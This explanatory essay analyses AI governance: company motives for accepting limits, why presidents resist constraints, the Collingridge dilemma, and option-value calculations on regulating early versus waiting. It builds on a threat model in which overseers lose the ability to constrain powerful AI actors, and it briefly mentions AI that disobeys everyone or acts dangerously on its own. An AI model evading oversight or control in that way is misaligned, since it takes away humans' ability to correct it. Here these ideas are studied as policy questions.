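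David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets regulation to work in its own favour. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. For example, a hypothetical $10 million audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. The objection would be much weaker if the law applied only to the largest developers, which Amodei's proposals focus on. But exempting small models has risks too, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

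Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, since under competition law rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". If a public body set the pace instead, the companies would have less need to negotiate it among themselves.

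Several kinds of evidence could help separate these motives. If a company accepts a disadvantage before its rivals do, that is evidence of fear. Anthropic's delay is hard to explain as capture alone, particularly because the company believed that pausing alone would help its competitors. But only Anthropic knows how ready it was to start training in November, and better security also has commercial value. It has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension while rivals were catching up would be much stronger evidence than the original six-week delay.

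The legislation Amodei favors counts against the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would want a single federal rulebook and immunity for those who follow it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both. He says states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had earlier accepted that federal law would displace state law on the safety functions it covered. Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill will be stronger evidence than an essay, though.

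OpenAI's president, Brockman, signed the November statement, but he also backs Leading the Future, the political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation. His signature would mean little if the committee went on opposing supporters of binding rules, so getting it to stop would be a simpler way to show that he means what he signed.

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition first, because he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, is more sceptical. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he doubts that an earlier call from Anthropic was a genuine attempt to slow down. The views of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to dismiss as a commercial strategy, because many of them own shares that a halt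 would probably make less valuable. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at the two companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Competition for employees also gives companies a reason to accept limits, regardless of who will win. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure works only while companies compete for researchers. If AI did most of the research, a chief executive could ignore what applicants wanted.

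An overseer can use a company's consent without knowing why the company gave it, but the motive affects how long the consent will last. A company that fears losing control of AI should still want limits after it pulls ahead, whereas one that agreed mainly to hold back its rivals would then have little reason to keep accepting limits.

Karpf's other objection applies whatever the motive. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission have no such backing, and it would take a law to keep them there if the company changed its mind. They may also hope to work for the company one day, since it can pay several times what they earn.

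### Why heads of government have less reason to agree

A president who has already won has less reason to accept limits than a company that doesn't know whether it will win a close race. Under Ginsburg's theory, the president's party still has some reason to want limits, because the other side may win the next election, but those limits would bind the party first.

Suppose unrestricted control of the government's AI is worth 100 in each presidential term to the party in office and nothing to the other party, and that a limit would give each of them 50. With square-root values as before, accepting the limit lowers the governing party's value in the current term from 10 to 7.1, a loss of 2.9. If it has an even chance of winning the next election, the limit raises its expected value in the following term from 5 to 7.1, a gain of 2.1. The loss is larger than the gain, so the governing party refuses.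 The opposition accepts because it gains in both terms.

If the limit took effect only after the election, the governing party would accept it too, since the limit would protect it if it lost and wouldn't constrain it during the current term. It would refuse even a delayed limit if it put its chance of re-election above 71%, and a president who could use AI to influence the election might well be that confident. A delayed start also gives people time to get the rule changed before it burdens anyone, a drawback also seen with the EU's AI Act.

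A company can also ask the state to bind it and its rivals at the same time, but a president has no higher authority to ask. The closest equivalent is a treaty with other heads of government, which a president who fears a foreign rival's AI might well want. Such a treaty would protect countries from one another, but it would protect a legislature or a court from its own president only if it also limited how governments use AI at home.

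A president who fears losing control of AI has a reason to accept some limits but not others. AI that disobeys everybody would threaten the president too, so a president might agree to strict rules on testing and security but reject a rule that military AI must refuse unlawful orders, because that would reduce the president's own control. The White House accord fits this pattern, because all four of its layers apply to companies. The administration also opposes binding rules for the companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the event to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

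South Korea's politicians agreed to create a constitutional court when the sitting president was about to leave and nobody knew who would be next. The United States will be in a similar position before the 2028 election, in which the constitution bars Trump from running. Members of both parties could then support limits on the president's use of AI that begin in January 2029, without knowing which party's president they would limit. Passing the limits would still require Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house, and neither party could be confident that the next president would obey them.

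## What acting early costs and how to choose the moment

Legislators who wanted to limit the next president's use of AI from January 2029 would have to write the rules before knowing what AI could do by then. If they waited to find out, they might no longer be able to impose rules. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem more generally in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

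### The Collingridge dilemma

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge's statement of the dilemma. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", because companies, jobs and habits have come to depend on the technology.

A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, accepts that the dilemma is real but argues that it is rarely disabling. Governments acted on car pollution only after millions of polluting cars were on the roads, but they did clean them up. People who want controls often lose at first, but as the harm grows, the evidence improves, engineers find cheaper remedies, and regulation catches up. The article counts this as success only if the delay doesn't cause a sudden collapse or irreversible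 damage.

The closing-window argument adds to the dilemma the risk that an actor may become too powerful for its overseer to constrain. Carmakers fought exhaust rules but never became strong enough to ignore them. If an AI company or a president became that strong, better evidence of harm would be of little use, because the overseer couldn't act on it.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. He favoured technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix, and distrusted those with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have most of these features. The same advice would favour early laws that legislators can easily amend, but a powerful company could also easily weaken such laws. A legislature could partly avoid this problem by making the technical details easy to change and the basic powers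 hard to change. For example, a statute could give inspectors a permanent right to enter a company and let an agency update the list of models they examine.

### What waiting is worth

*Option value* is economists' term for what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed one version of the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is.

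Suppose the farmland would be worth 100 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances. The forest is worth 90 on average, so clearing it now looks slightly better. But an owner who waits to find out can keep the forest if it is worth 160 and clear it if it is worth 20, which gives an average of 130. Waiting is worth up to 30 more than clearing now, minus any farm income lost in the meantime. If the owner won't learn anything by waiting, waiting adds no value.

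In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills early. A regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it understands the problem, and a rushed law gives up some of that flexibility. Rinehart also notes that regulators already have many tools, including consumer protection law and product recalls. Laws can be hard to reverse because companies organise themselves around them, and a legislature that has just passed one may not return to the subject for years.

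However, the effects of delay can be irreversible too. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity to some extent if it may do irreversible damage. The OECD describes how both choices can be irreversible in the case of global warming, where governments can't recover what they spend on prevention and can't undo the warming if they wait. So irreversibility alone doesn't favour either acting early or waiting. In a climate exercise, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a nearby tipping point favour early action.

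Rinehart's argument also assumes that a regulator's authority will still work when it is needed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about businesses deciding when to adopt AI, cites earlier research warning that a later choice counts as an option only if its holder has a credible right to exercise it. According to the closing-window argument, overseers can't count on having that right.

### A year's delay in figures

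Suppose a constraint adopted now is worth 60. A better-informed one next year would be worth 80 if overseers could still impose it, and nothing otherwise. If *q* is the chance that they lose that ability by then, the expected value of waiting is 80 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 60 only if *q* is below 25%. If *q* is 40%, waiting is worth 48, and overseers should act now.

Suppose a preparatory measure reduces the payoff by 2 but cuts the chance of losing the ability from 40% to 10%. Preparing and then waiting is worth 72 − 2 = 70, which is more than either acting now or waiting unprepared.

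Overseers might also impose the cruder constraint now and replace it next year if they still can. If the cruder constraint is worth 60 whether or not they keep that ability, they have a 60% chance of getting 80 and a 40% chance of getting 60, which averages 72. But the first constraint may make its replacement harder to pass. If it halves the chance of a replacement, the average falls to 66, and preparing is better again.

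| What overseers do | Value when *q* starts at 40% |
|---|---|
| Wait a year without preparing | 48 |
| Act now and keep the constraint | 60 |
| Act now, with an even chance of replacing it if still able | 66 |
| Prepare, then wait a year | 70 |
| Act now and replace it if still able | 72 |

The 25% threshold is sensitive to how much overseers would learn. If next year's constraint would be worth only 65, they should act now unless *q* is below about 8%. If it would be worth 120, they can wait even if *q* is as high as 50%. Harm during the year also lowers the threshold. If a year without the constraint does 10 worth of damage, the threshold falls from 25% to 12.5%.

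Nobody can yet estimate most of these inputs. The chance of losing the ability depends on thresholds that, as Barnett warned, may be visible only after they are crossed. Overseers can't estimate how much better next year's constraint would be without knowing roughly what they will learn by then. They also don't know how much any preparatory measure would reduce the danger. The cost of such a measure is the easiest figure to find, because much of it appears in a budget. This is a good reason to begin with preparation. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, overseers who prepared and waited will have lost only 2.

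### Measures that keep later limits possible

Barnett recommends several measures of this kind, which he expects to cost relatively little now. Governments would find existing stockpiles of AI chips and require new chips to have location reporting that owners can't switch off. They would limit exports of chipmaking equipment to keep production in a few places, and fund research into how to check what chips are doing. AI developers would have to report their models' capabilities, their accidents and their chips, and the law would protect whistleblowers on their staff. The government could also place permanent inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The United States and China could start exchanging information about their largest data centres.

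These measures would keep it possible to restrain AI development, but that isn't always the same as restraining a principal. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Governments would then know where the chips were, but a few companies would control even more of them. The reporting rules and resident inspectors look more useful against the head of a company, because they would help an overseer detect a breach. None of the measures limits a president, and a register of every AI chip could even help a president control the industry.

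In a draft of *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock add better pay for government experts and a reserve corps of specialists the government could call on in an emergency. They think governments should spend almost any amount on such preparation, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because AI could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The only drawback they take seriously is slower innovation, and they expect these measures to slow it very little. They answer the objection that a government with more regulatory power may use it unwisely by saying that these powers are modest and that elected branches should supervise the regulators. These limits seem to offer better protection against an overzealous agency than against a president who directs the agency and has a majority in Congress.

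### Why Anthropic waited

Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay why Anthropic had preferred transparency to binding rules in 2023 and 2024. The company expected that AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. Laws written then might have created much pointless work and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators could write more precise rules later.

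He says Anthropic had seen this problem several times in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company commits to a list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, requirements that hardly matter can easily take 95% of the effort (the figure is illustrative), while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than a legislature can change a law.

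By June 2026 he thought the balance had changed. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading models were a serious danger to computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow. He now wanted an agency something like the Federal Aviation Administration for AI. Outside testing for four kinds of risk would be compulsory, and the government could block models that failed. He still opposed going straight to the much stricter rules that might suit a technology as dangerous as nuclear material.

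The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the head of a company that benefited from the lack of binding rules. In the same essay, he also says that transparency "felt like all that was possible" because most policymakers didn't want to do more. We therefore can't tell to what extent Anthropic waited by choice rather than because it had no alternative. He also worried that even the new willingness to act was at least a year behind the technology. At the recent pace, the length of task that models can complete more than quadruples in a year.

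*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which people scale a technology up and see what happens, from learning by waiting, in which understanding improves with time alone. Learning by doing risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, and learning by waiting delays the benefits. The paper shows mathematically that when a regulator doesn't know how a firm learns, a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted over time, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time.

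A legislature that waits while companies carry on as before relies heavily on learning by doing, and the activity it learns from may also be widening the capability gap. A speed limit would let it learn while the gap grew more slowly, but only if it could enforce the limit.

### Two earlier calls for urgency

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no discernible pause followed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The letter warned that laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build systems nobody could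 reliably control, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop. It didn't give a date after which governments could no longer act.

California's legislature passed a more specific measure, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that legislators had regulated earlier technologies only after they did harm and should act sooner this time. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Amodei had written two public letters about the bill and says he had mixed feelings about it.

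Winter and Bullock think the $100 million threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivalled the best available and apparently cost less than $6 million to train, not counting earlier research and experiments. The threshold would have been a poor way to find every dangerous model, but it would still have covered the most expensive ones, which matter more for judging whether a large company is becoming too powerful to oversee.

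California still had a chance to regulate after the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned, warned that the opportunity to set effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has since passed a law that will require developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon start approving organisations that verify AI risks.

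Delay still had a drawback, since California spent a year without a law and then got a weaker one. It is hard to say how much SB 1047 would have prevented. For example, being able to shut a model down would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face as it happened, because OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until days later.

Neither case shows that overseers lost the ability to act. In June 2026, more than three years after the letter, the US government could still force a leading company to withdraw its models. This is strong evidence against the view that the window would almost certainly close within a year or two, but weaker evidence against more moderate fears. If the chance of losing control had been 25% a year, the government would have had a 42% chance of keeping it for three years. At 60% a year, it would have had only a 6% chance. Past warnings that proved premature are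 also weak evidence about 2027 if AI research is now moving twice as fast.

### Rules that come too soon, and rules that pile up

Critics of early regulation use the European Union's AI Act as their main example. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) objects that the act sorts uses of AI into risk categories, which assumes that people can define and contain the risks in advance. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. Winter and Bullock credit the act with good procedures for updating its details but complain that its central definitions are fixed. The act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, which also suggests that lawmakers set deadlines before they knew how companies could meet them.

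The Centre for Future Generations thinks the EU's efforts "risk being premature" and could commit EU institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. It also believes time to shape AI is running out. Both can be true because a government can act too early on one problem and too late on another. The centre points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover defence or the concentration of power.

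Detailed rules can go out of date quickly. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and Winter and Bullock write that personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also argue that heavy regulation of nuclear power kept people burning fossil fuels, and that the resulting air pollution killed hundreds of thousands. *Social Control of Technological Risks* agrees that nuclear power has been far safer than coal, but credits much of that record to precautions that engineers built into the plants, so we can't tell from this history which rules were excessive.

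Governments can also deregulate too soon. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to replace the state laws with federal ones.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) worry that the United States has built up a regulatory debt by stretching old laws to cover new technologies, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic. They compare this to *technical debt*, the programmers' term for shortcuts in software that make every later change harder. They accept that laws for a few leading AI companies may be necessary today, but they want Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, competition and data protection, instead of adding more patches.

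They don't measure this debt, and some patches may help later reform by teaching regulators how the industry works. Still, their concern is a reason to doubt that a legislature can always pass a crude law now and replace it later. In the example, accounting for that doubt reduced the value of acting now from 72 to 66.

Leicht wants Congress to pass a minimal bill soon rather than wait for a better one, because the executive branch will keep gaining control over AI while legislators work on it. He adds that laws passed in a crisis often give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after September 11, 2001. For a legislature worried about a president, waiting for a disaster to create political support could therefore be worse than passing nothing. The resulting law might impose strict rules on companies and let the president decide how to apply them.

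### Limits that need little foresight

The downside of acting early depends on how much a limit assumes about future technology. A cap on training runs assumes that computing power will remain a good guide to how dangerous a model is. Amodei's proposed ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States assumes much less, since legislators don't need to know which models will control the weapons. He also proposes that anyone facing government action have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. That standard would rise automatically as the government's AI improved.

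Legislators would learn little from another year of research on whether a president should be able to send autonomous weapons against citizens. If a ban passed this year is worth 60 and a better version passed next year would be worth 62, a 4% chance of losing the ability to pass it is enough to justify acting now. But a year of research might greatly improve rules on how to test models for biological risks, so a legislature might do better to hire the testers and get access to the models first, and settle the detailed standards later.
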